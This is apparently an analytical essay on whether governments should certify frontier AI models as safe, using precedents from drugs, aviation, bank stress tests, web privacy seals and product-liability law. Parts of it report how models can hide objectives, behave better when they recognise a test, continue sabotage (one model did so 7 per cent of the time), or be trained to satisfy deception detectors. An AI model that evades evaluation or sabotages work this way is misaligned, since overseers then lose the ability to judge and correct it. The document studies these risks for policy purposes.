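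Testers can also make the test more like ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave, and compares the forecasts with about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. The study left out business customers and the coding tool Codex, so even an accurate forecast would not cover some of the uses in which a model can do the most damage.

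### Claims that something is absent

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a May 2026 paper by Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs, makes the most direct case against safety verdicts. It concentrates on claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A model that hides an objective throughout the tests will have the same record as a model that never had one. Better tests may catch more models that hide things badly, but they can't distinguish a model that hides its objective throughout from one that has none.

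They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what testers saw to what officials assert. A fragile claim can still be true. In a survey of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary schemes, they found a recurring mismatch between the claims these documents call for and the access outside testers have. They acknowledge that some of this is their own judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

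Seth and Sankarapu think tests can show that a model has an ability, and can put bounds on bias or on how well a model copes with specified disturbances. They therefore leave room for many certificates, as long as the certificates don't claim to rule out something hidden.

The simplest reply to the four-premise argument is that a body can issue a certificate without asserting that a model is safe. It could certify that the 1 March version of Tarn-4 completed no more than 30 per cent of a named set of tasks under stated conditions. The body would not be claiming any limit on the harm Tarn-4 could cause in the world, so most of the objections would not apply. But a hospital or school that wanted to know whether Tarn-4 was safe would still not have an answer.

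### Adding evidence to the tests

A developer can also support a broader claim with evidence from outside the tests. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tarn might argue that its model won't noticeably increase successful attacks by unskilled people. As evidence, it could offer the low score on the intrusion tasks, trials of a filter that blocks hacking requests, records of how quickly its staff close suspicious accounts, and proof that it can withdraw the model within an hour. Because the argument uses several kinds of evidence, it can still hold if one part is wrong.

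The extra layers help more if they fail independently. If the filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and the account monitors miss one in 20, together they miss one in 2,000 if their mistakes are unrelated. But a request that looks innocent enough to get past the filter will often get past the monitors too. In the worst case, the monitors catch nothing that the filter missed, and the two together still miss one in 100.

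Barnett and Thiergart also argue that many safety cases for AI depend on the assumption that a model can't do harm with an ability it didn't show in tests. A safety case built that way has the same weakness as the tests. Tarn could avoid this by assuming that its model is both capable and hostile and showing that it still couldn't do much harm, for instance because a person must approve every risky action. That would be a claim about Tarn's precautions, and it would hold only where Tarn controls how people use the model.

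Supporters of certification also point out that regulators in other industries approve products without being certain they are safe. Drug regulators, for example, often approve a drug after trials on a few thousand people. If 3,000 patients take it without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 serious reactions among ten million later patients. Regulators accept that risk because untreated illness also does harm, and they keep watching for problems after approval.

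Aviation regulators certify safety even further beyond what tests alone can show. Under the rules for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. That is more than 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate it by flying. Certifiers instead rely on analysis of the design, backup systems, tests of individual parts and what investigators have learned from decades of accidents.

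Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. AI tests also have a problem that drug trials don't, because a model may behave better when it is being tested. The comparison with other industries does defeat one argument against certification, that it requires proof of safety. But those industries also rely on a lot of knowledge besides test results, and most of that knowledge doesn't exist for frontier models.

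The most promising source of such knowledge is probably the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors of this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They propose that testers repeat such checks in a secure computing environment, against thresholds that the developer can't lower, and publish the outcome whether or not it confirms the developer's claim. They call this a pilot because a detector could work on the examples and still miss what matters. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the detector. They would reconsider if, within two or three years, ordinary tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release.

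### Whether published findings have the same problem

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can mislead whether the testing body certifies the model or only reports what it finds. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works well when a company is keeping an understandable system secret. A court could order the maker of a simple sentencing tool to reveal its formula, and any statistician could then check it. But when the system itself distorts its evaluation, testers can publish everything they saw without revealing what they missed.

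The Volkswagen case supports him. If American officials had published only their laboratory measurements, without issuing a certificate, every figure would have been accurate and buyers would still have thought the cars were clean. Likewise, the statement "Tarn-4 attempted no sabotage in 500 simulated tasks" would still be true if the model had behaved better than usual because it was being tested, but it would be as poor a guide to the model's behaviour next month as a certificate based on the same tasks.

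A report can include doubts about the tests more easily than a certificate can. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that none of the models in one set of tests had sabotaged research unprompted. When the institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute cautioned that its methods were still in development and that models were increasingly aware of being tested. Readers of the report can therefore give the findings of no sabotage less weight. A certificate based on the same findings could include the caution, but it would then cast doubt on what it certified.

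Li and colleagues want testers to publish a score for how easily models can recognise each test. Testers could also release transcripts, where that is safe, so that outsiders could look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. This information would help a certifier as much as a reader, so premise 4 counts against certificates mainly when they omit it.

Bad test results are usually more reliable evidence than good ones. If a model helps with an attack even though it suspects it is being watched, most people would conclude that it might also help when unobserved. But that inference can be wrong if the model helped because it had worked out that the victims were imaginary.

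## What a pass or fail tells the public compared with full results

Testers can explain every doubt about their methods in a full report, but few of the people who use a model will read it. A head teacher choosing a homework assistant only wants to know whether to buy it. Supporters of certification think an expert should read the report for her and give a verdict. Critics say an official verdict can create false legitimacy by giving a model more credibility than the tests justify. Both sides make claims about how people respond to verdicts, which researchers have studied for medicines, websites and, more recently, AI products.

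### Why buyers want a verdict

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad, using second-hand cars as his example. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth £10,000 and the other half are "lemons" worth £4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about £7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the lemons are left.

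*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies this idea to AI. An AI system can look highly accurate and still have hidden defects, and its users often have no way to check. As a result, a company that spends a year improving its safeguards may be unable to charge more than one that didn't. A reliable certificate would let the careful company prove that its system is better to buyers who don't understand the technology.

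A certifier that has measured a product could publish the score, but many don't. One explanation from economists is that withholding the score can benefit the certifier. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that has no competitors and chooses what to reveal to buyers. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

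Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. The certifier passes everything except the very worst products. Buyers then value a certified product at about 0.5, the average, and assume that anything without a certificate is nearly worthless. Almost every seller will therefore pay close to 0.5 for a certificate, even one whose product is worth 0.05. The certifier collects a large fee from nearly everyone, but buyers learn almost nothing, because they would have guessed 0.5 anyway.

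Lizzeri's result is mainly a warning about private certifiers, because a government institute doesn't set out to maximise fees. But an institute may want other things from developers, such as early access to their models, and a pass mark that nearly everyone can meet could help it stay on good terms with them. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know.

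### When a pass mark tells buyers more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) found that even a certifier that only wants buyers to know as much as possible may do better to withhold exact scores, because more sellers will then agree to a test.

In their simplest example, quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each seller knows its own quality and decides whether to pay for a test that measures quality perfectly. The test's cost is in the same units as quality, so a cost of 0.45 is nearly half the difference in value between the best and worst products.

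Suppose the test costs 0.45 and the certifier publishes exact scores. A seller with a quality of 0.9 receives 0.9 from buyers and keeps 0.45 after paying for the test. It would also have received 0.45 without the test, because that is the average quality of the untested products. Any seller with a lower score would be worse off applying, so only the top 10 per cent take the test. Buyers know exactly how good those products are, but have to treat the other 90 per cent as if they were all the same.

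Suppose the certifier sets a pass mark at 0.5 and publishes nothing else. Buyers value a product that passes at 0.75, the average of the top half, and any other product at 0.25. A pass is therefore worth 0.5 to a seller and costs 0.45, so every seller in the top half applies. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.55 would not have paid to publish that score, but it will pay for a pass because buyers will then value the product at 0.75.

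Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare the schemes by their mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between a product's true quality and buyers' estimate of it. With exact scores, sellers apply only if their quality is at least twice the cost of the test, c, and the error is 2c³/3. With a pass mark at 0.5, the error is 1/48 as long as the test costs no more than 0.5. If nobody took a test, the error would be 1/12.

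| Cost of the test | What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Exact scores | Top 10 per cent | 0.061 |
| 0.45 | Pass mark at 0.5 | Top 50 per cent | 0.021 |
| 0.45 | "Pass" from 0.45, exact scores from 0.9 | Top 55 per cent | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | Exact scores | Top 80 per cent | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | Pass mark at 0.5 | Top 50 per cent | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | "Pass" from 0.1, exact scores from 0.2 | Top 90 per cent | 0.0002 |

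The pass mark leaves about a third as much error as exact scores do when the test is expensive, but about 30 times as much when it is cheap. Both leave the same error when the test costs about 0.315.

The mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, does best at both costs. The certifier gives exact scores to the best products and a plain pass to a middle group. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when testing is voluntary and costs something, the best policy is always a pass mark or an honors scheme, never publishing every exact score. A plain pass mark can be best if testing is expensive and most products are poor.

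These results apply only when sellers can choose whether to be certified. If the law requires a test, the certifier doesn't need to attract sellers, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that less exact labels would then hurt consumers. Existing environmental labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. Product review websites, which don't need a manufacturer's permission, also tend to publish detailed scores.

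The same distinction applies to government AI testers. CAISI could publish detailed comparisons of DeepSeek's models because anyone can download the models. The EU AI Office can demand access, so it doesn't need to offer developers a vague grade to win their cooperation. The argument for a simple pass is strongest for AISI, because it depends on developers' consent, but AISI has ruled out calling any system safe. Early on, it hid models' identities behind names like Purple. This may have had a similar effect to a coarse grade, since a company has less to fear from a bad score that nobody can trace to it.

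The cost of testing probably varies widely between companies. A frontier developer has to lend staff and perhaps delay a launch by a few weeks. That is unlikely to cost a third of the difference in value between an excellent model and a terrible one, so exact scores would inform the public better by the logic of the example. The same test might ruin a small company like the invented Pell, which sells CV-screening software.

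The example also assumes that sellers know their quality before they apply, but AI developers often don't. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite work by Rosar and Schulte on cautious participants who worry about a bad result. These participants are often more willing to volunteer for a pass-fail test, provided nobody who deserves to fail can pass it. AI testers can't promise that yet. The example's assumption of perfect measurement is even less realistic, since a model may recognise the test and its score may depend on how much computing power the testers allowed.

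Research on energy labels is evidence against another defence of simple grades, that ordinary people can't understand exact figures. In 2005 Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to consider replacing the figures on its compulsory energy label with a star rating. The FTC ran tests and found that consumers learned most from exact information about expected energy costs. That finding may not apply to AI test results, because people already understand a yearly electricity bill but not a score on a hacking benchmark.

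### What people think drug approval means

The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs, so the public can see the full results as well as the verdict, but most people see only the verdict. The assessments typically run to hundreds of pages, and Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) called them "practically inaccessible" in *The Drug Facts Box*.

A study published in 2011 asked 2,944 American adults what FDA approval meant. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39 per cent wrongly believed that the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

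Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether a short explanation helped people choose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks, which is what patients care about. One group received no explanation. A second read that a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, and a third read this along with advice to ask for a drug that reduces heart attacks. The drug that reduced heart attacks was chosen by 59 per cent of the group with no explanation and 71 per cent of each of the other two.

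They repeated the exercise with two heartburn drugs, one new and one that had been on the market for eight years. Among people who read that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety, 53 per cent chose the older one, compared with 34 per cent of those who read nothing. Again, adding advice made no difference.

This is encouraging for testers who want to report without giving instructions, since a sentence or two of plain information helped people draw the right conclusion. But almost three in ten of those who read it still chose the drug with no proven effect on heart attacks. The choices were also hypothetical, and the trial measured which drug people picked, not whether they understood what approval means.

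Patients can also misunderstand what a drug's approval means. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, an interview study about cancer drugs, found that many American patients correctly took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant that the drug "helps most people" or was better than the standard treatment. Few knew that the FDA has different routes to approval, some of which require less evidence at first.

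*Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a survey of 226 pharmacists. Of those who answered the question, 91 per cent knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But 83 per cent wrongly believed that approval requires results that are clinically significant, statistically significant or both. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, pharmacists seem to overestimate the evidence behind the approved drugs they dispense.

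Approval can also hide how close a decision was. Schwartz and Woloshin describe how the FDA approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept against the recommendation of its own medical and statistical reviewers. The label, which the manufacturer writes and the FDA approves, didn't alert doctors to that disagreement. Doctors could find it in the FDA's review but had no particular reason to look there.

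The Drug Facts Box, a proposed one-page summary, gives more than a verdict but less than a full report. It shows what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. For example, the official label for Abilify, an antipsychotic that some patients take alongside an antidepressant, reported only that it was superior to a placebo. According to the box, patients who took Abilify improved by an average of three more points on a 60-point depression scale than those given a placebo, and an extra 21 per cent of them developed severe restlessness.

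In a trial with 231 people, 68 per cent of those who saw drug advertisements containing a drug facts box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw ordinary advertisements. In an earlier study, 97 per cent of participants could read the percentages in the box correctly. Schwartz and Woloshin have an interest in the idea because they invented the box and declared shares in a company they co-founded. But their results are strong evidence that the public can cope with more than a pass or a fail.

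AI testers could write a similar page for the invented model Tarn-4, stating how many of the 50 break-ins it completed, how rival models did and what the testers left out. Explaining what the results mean for a particular buyer would be harder. The drug trial measured roughly what a patient wants to know, whether her depression will improve, but a school can learn little from nine simulated break-ins about whether Tarn-4 will harm its pupils.

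### A seal that attracted untrustworthy websites

Even if people understand a certificate, it may go to the wrong products. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that charged them up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to websites, counted the junk mail that followed and tested their downloads for spyware.

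By these measures, 5.4 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without one. Edelman points out that a certificate can reassure a rational buyer only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But in his data, about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

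Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the sellers a buyer would most want to avoid. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, but a site that visitors have reason to doubt may gain a lot. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, those doubtful sites get certified. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites told it about themselves, and it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

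The seal's record also got worse. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, but by January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy. He included less popular sites in this count and judged early members by their later behaviour. He suggests some users were slow to notice the decline. Respectable early members such as Microsoft had given the seal a good name, which later members could exploit.

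TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, calling its process rigorous and reporting that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures don't refute Edelman's point, because a certifier can turn some applicants away and still admit a worse group than average. The FTC (2015) later approved a settlement in which TRUSTe paid $200,000 over allegations that, between 2006 and 2013, it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

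A better objection is that Edelman judged the seal by the wrong standard. TRUSTe's privacy seal certified that a site disclosed how it used personal information. It did not restrict spam or spyware. A site could say in its privacy policy that it would share email addresses, keep the seal and leave its users with a lot of junk mail. Signing up through one member's form led to 485 emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users saw the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, many of the certificates may have been accurate and still misled people. A certificate that covered only Tarn-4's hacking ability could mislead a school in the same way.

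A rival seal, BBBOnLine, investigated applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Stricter checks probably help, as Edelman argues from this result, but three sites are too few to prove it, and the apparent advantage disappeared when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

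### How labels affect trust in AI

Experiments with AI labels are newer, and their results are mixed. Many measure what people say about an imagined product. The most recent, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), tested warnings rather than approvals. The experiment involved 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one inclined to flatter and agree with its users. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a notice that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

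The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings made people trust the system's morals and competence a little less. The largest of these effects was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had seen no label would trust the system more than one who had seen the warning about 55 per cent of the time. The warnings had only a limited effect on whether the system's advice swayed people. A testing body that publishes bad findings about a popular chatbot might therefore change what people think of it without much changing how they use it.

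Approval labels had clearer effects in three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw descriptions of AI systems, some of which carried a "Trustworthy AI" certification label. The label increased trust in the systems and willingness to use them, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had only 128 participants, mostly young people in Germany recruited through social media and direct messages.

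In these experiments, researchers chose which systems carried a label, and nobody had tested the systems. The higher trust therefore shows only that people respond to a label when they can't check the basis for it, not that labels help them choose better products. Whether that response would help or harm people depends on whether the certifier was right.

De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. A voluntary certificate could therefore hurt companies that never applied, including small ones that couldn't afford the test. It might also pressure them to apply, which a government might welcome.

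People's trust may change once they have used the product. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of a study called *Certified But Imperfect*, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people gave a certified system an average trust score of 3.53 and an uncertified one 3.19, and those with the certified system were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. People were more disappointed when a certified system did badly than when an uncertified one did, and that disappointment reduced their trust. But certification also made people more likely to follow correct advice from an unreliable system.

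Users can learn from experience that they trust a system too much if it makes visible mistakes many times a day. Experience helps much less with the dangers that government institutes test for. A hospital would learn within weeks if a certified model often misread scans, but it could use the model for years without learning whether it would help someone attack the hospital's network.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals for verification, which checks a system against a formal specification, although they understood these seals least. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on AI job interviews, found that how fair people considered the process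 depended heavily on how trustworthy they found the label. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) said the responsible authority and their own experience were among the main things that would increase their trust.

If people trust a label largely because of who issued it, one from a respected government institute should have more effect than one from an unknown company. It would also do more harm if it were wrong. Developers already benefit from this trust when they mention in launch announcements that a government institute has tested their model.

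*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes a proposed "trust tipping point" that might explain some of the disagreement. On this theory, a label increases trust in a system people consider fairly untrustworthy, but adds nothing once they trust it enough. Companies the public already doubts would then gain the most from an AI certificate, much as Edelman found with websites, and many of them could apply to a careless certifier.

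### When European supervisors dropped the pass mark

European bank supervisors have tried both announcing passes and failures in stress tests and publishing the results without a verdict. In these tests, they calculate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Supervisors express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

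In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors announced that 84 of 91 banks, including Allied Irish Banks, had passed an EU-wide stress test. By the end of the year Ireland had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and the Irish state had taken control of Allied Irish.

The committee's successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), tested 90 banks in 2011 and passed 82. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia finished with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. Three months later it collapsed, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia depended on short-term loans that lenders had stopped renewing, and the EBA had tested the bank's capital rather than its ability to keep borrowing. Even if the EBA's calculation was correct, depositors could have learned little from the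 pass about the danger Dexia was in.

In 2011 the EBA announced which banks had passed and also published thousands of figures about each bank, including how much of each country's government debt it held. Investors who thought the official scenario was too mild could use these figures to work out what a Greek default would do. But the German bank Helaba, which disagreed with the EBA about what counted as capital and was heading for a fail, refused to let it publish the bank's detailed results. Helaba behaved much like the reluctant sellers Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe.

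Publishing exact results can also do harm in banking, because depositors who learn that a bank is weak may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In a review of research on how much information to reveal, the economist Emir Kamenica notes that giving the public only partial information about banks' solvency might make everyone better off, even if everyone is fully rational. AI testers have a similar reason to withhold the working details of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often such attacks succeed.

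In its 2014 stress test, the European Banking Authority (EBA) set the pass mark at 5.5 per cent, and 24 of 123 banks fell short. Its next test, in 2016, had no pass mark, and the EBA simply published the results for 51 banks. It explained that most banks had rebuilt their capital. Supervisors would instead use the results in their regular reviews of each bank, and could set requirements to suit its circumstances.

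Analysts and journalists ranked the banks anyway, and many still used the old pass mark of 5.5 per cent. Two banks failed by that standard. The test's hypothetical recession wiped out all the capital of Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena, leaving it at minus 2.4 per cent, and Allied Irish finished at 4.3 per cent. The EBA had also published figures using a more lenient definition of capital, under which Allied Irish would have passed with 7.4 per cent. Without an official pass mark, readers had to choose both the definition and the threshold, and headlines rarely had room to explain either choice.

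The detailed results identified Monte dei Paschi as the weakest bank. It announced a plan to raise €5 billion on the day they came out, failed to find enough investors, and ended up largely in the hands of the Italian state. But the old pass mark of 5.5 per cent was a poor guide to which bank would collapse next. Spain's Banco Popular had finished at about 6.6 per cent, and in June 2017, after customers had withdrawn billions of euros, the European authorities sold it to Santander for one euro. Anyone who relied on the old mark was wrong about Banco Popular, but the EBA had not told them this time that the bank had passed.

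## Whether approval moves blame from the developer to the state

The European Banking Authority passed Dexia three months before the bank collapsed. A government institute that approved AI models could make a similar mistake, and opponents of approval worry that people harmed by an approved model would then struggle to find anyone liable to compensate them.

Suppose a government institute certifies that a model gives unskilled attackers no substantial help, and a teenager then uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital sues the developer, which shows the court the certificate and argues that it can't have been careless if the government's experts were satisfied. The hospital then sues the institute, which replies that the law protects officials who make this kind of judgement. If both arguments succeed, the hospital bears the whole cost unless it can recover money from the teenager.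 American courts have accepted each argument in some cases and rejected it in others.

### When approval protects the maker

A company can defend itself by showing that it obeyed the safety rules. Under the weaker version of this defence, a jury may count compliance as evidence of care but still decide that the company should have done more. Under the stronger version, compliance ends the case. An American company can get much the same result from federal pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most injury claims rest on state law, so pre-emption can leave an injured person with no claim.

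In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court rejected a patient's claims against Medtronic because the FDA had approved its device. In 1996 one of the company's balloon catheters had burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. Riegel and his wife argued that Medtronic had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly. The FDA had approved it through its most demanding procedure, which takes the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The justices decided by eight votes to one that the Riegels' claims under New York law would impose such requirements.

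Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a jury sees the harm from a dangerous design but not its benefits, because the patients it helped are not in court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. Congress had passed the law after faulty devices injured many people, and she found it hard to believe that Congress meant to take away their way of getting compensation without saying so. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, but that doesn't help someone hurt by a device that met them. According to Fox Business' *Supreme Court sets high bar for medical device lawsuits*, makers of devices approved this way have rarely had to pay compensation since the ruling.

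The Court reached the opposite result for a drug a year later, in *Wyeth v Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into her vein and it reached an artery. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth, the manufacturer, should have warned more strongly about this method of injection. It awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label.

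The justices held by six votes to three that the FDA's approval was not a complete defence. FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. Wyeth might have escaped liability if it had clearly shown that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. The trial judge had applied the weaker version of the compliance defence, telling jurors they could consider the FDA's approval but that it did not prove the warnings adequate.

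The majority also thought that lawsuits help regulators. The FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, manufacturers know more about their own products, and injured people who sue can reveal unknown hazards. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to AI, since government testers may have a model for a few weeks, while its developer can watch millions of people use it.

The two cases came out differently mainly because Congress wrote a pre-emption clause for medical devices but not for drugs. The depth of the review also matters. Most new devices reach the American market by a quicker route, in which the FDA checks only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court ruled in 1996 that this check does not block lawsuits in the same way, because it is "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2005 the FDA let 3,148 devices through by the quicker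 route and fully approved 32, so only about one in a hundred came with the legal protection that Medtronic had.

The American clearances of 2026 would probably give AI developers little protection from liability. President Trump's June order set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the Levine case, the FDA had declared that its approvals overrode state law, but the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight, partly because Congress had not authorised the agency to decide the question. A White House "green light" based on unpublished criteria would be an even weaker ground for overriding state law. OpenAI could still tell a jury that officials had tested GPT-5.6 before its launch, and some jurors would no doubt find that persuasive.

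### When an injured person can sue the certifier

Nobody can sue the American government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes "discretionary" functions, which are broadly decisions officials are free to make on policy grounds.

In 1973 a fire in a lavatory filled a Boeing 707 with smoke, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline (Varig) and the passengers' families argued that officials had negligently certified the design, because the lavatory's towel bin could not contain a fire as the rules required. The Supreme Court heard their case together with one about a smaller plane, in which a faulty fuel line to a cabin heater had started a fire that killed four people. That plane's owner had bought it partly because officials had certified the heater's installation.

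Chief Justice Burger (1984), writing for a unanimous court in *United States v. Varig Airlines*, rejected both claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had fewer than 400 engineers and could only spot-check manufacturers' work, and nothing in the records showed that an inspector had ever looked at the bin or the heater. He wrote that the agency's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it", and that how much to check was a policy choice judges should not second-guess.

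So an owner who had relied on an official certificate got nothing from the government that issued it. But Burger also wrote that the manufacturer and the operator have the duty to meet the safety standards, and his ruling did not protect either from lawsuits.

The government has less protection from lawsuits when officials break a mandatory rule. In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, then two months old, caught polio from a vaccine, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family argued that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required, and had knowingly released a batch that failed safety standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the justices unanimously let the suit go ahead, because officials have no discretion to ignore a binding instruction. If the officials had followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer, the government's protection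 would depend on whether they had made a policy judgement or only applied scientific standards.

The decision has not made it much easier to sue over aircraft certificates. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court held that an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft was still a discretionary act.

These rulings give agencies a reason to prefer vague standards. If the law required an American institute to refuse any model that completed more than 30 per cent of a named set of tasks, the institute could face a lawsuit for knowingly approving one that completed 40 per cent. If the law instead required it to approve models whose risks were "acceptable", it would be much safer from lawsuits, but the public would learn less from its approvals. Secrecy is another obstacle to suing, because someone harmed by a model that the White House had cleared would have to show that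 officials had broken a mandatory rule, and the administration has refused to publish its framework.

### Who paid for the PIP implants

European notified bodies are often private companies that manufacturers choose and pay. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) before its breast implants went on sale. Between 2001 and 2010, PIP sold almost a million implants filled with a cheap homemade gel instead of the silicone it was supposed to use. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports an estimate of 400,000 victims. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, PIP went into liquidation, and large numbers of patients sued TÜV for compensation.

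Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records. A German appeal court had rejected her claim, partly because it thought TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients.

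The European judges took a different view of the work's purpose. They explained in a press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), that a notified body takes part in the procedure to protect the people who will use the device. But they found that it has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read invoices, and must take such steps only when it has evidence that a device may break the rules. If it fails to do so, national law determines whether it must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

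French patients did better, though it took them a decade. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. About 1,700 women faced repaying their compensation until France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018. Medical Xpress (2018) quoted the high court's finding that "vigilance" is "an obligation".

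In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. Other French appeal courts reached "very different decisions", according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The Paris court held TÜV responsible only from September 2006, and the Versailles court rejected claims from more than 200 women living in Sweden.

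The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023, overturned both restrictions and sent the unresolved claims to a court in Lyon. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it held that once there are warning signs, a notified body must check the devices, examine raw material records or visit without notice.

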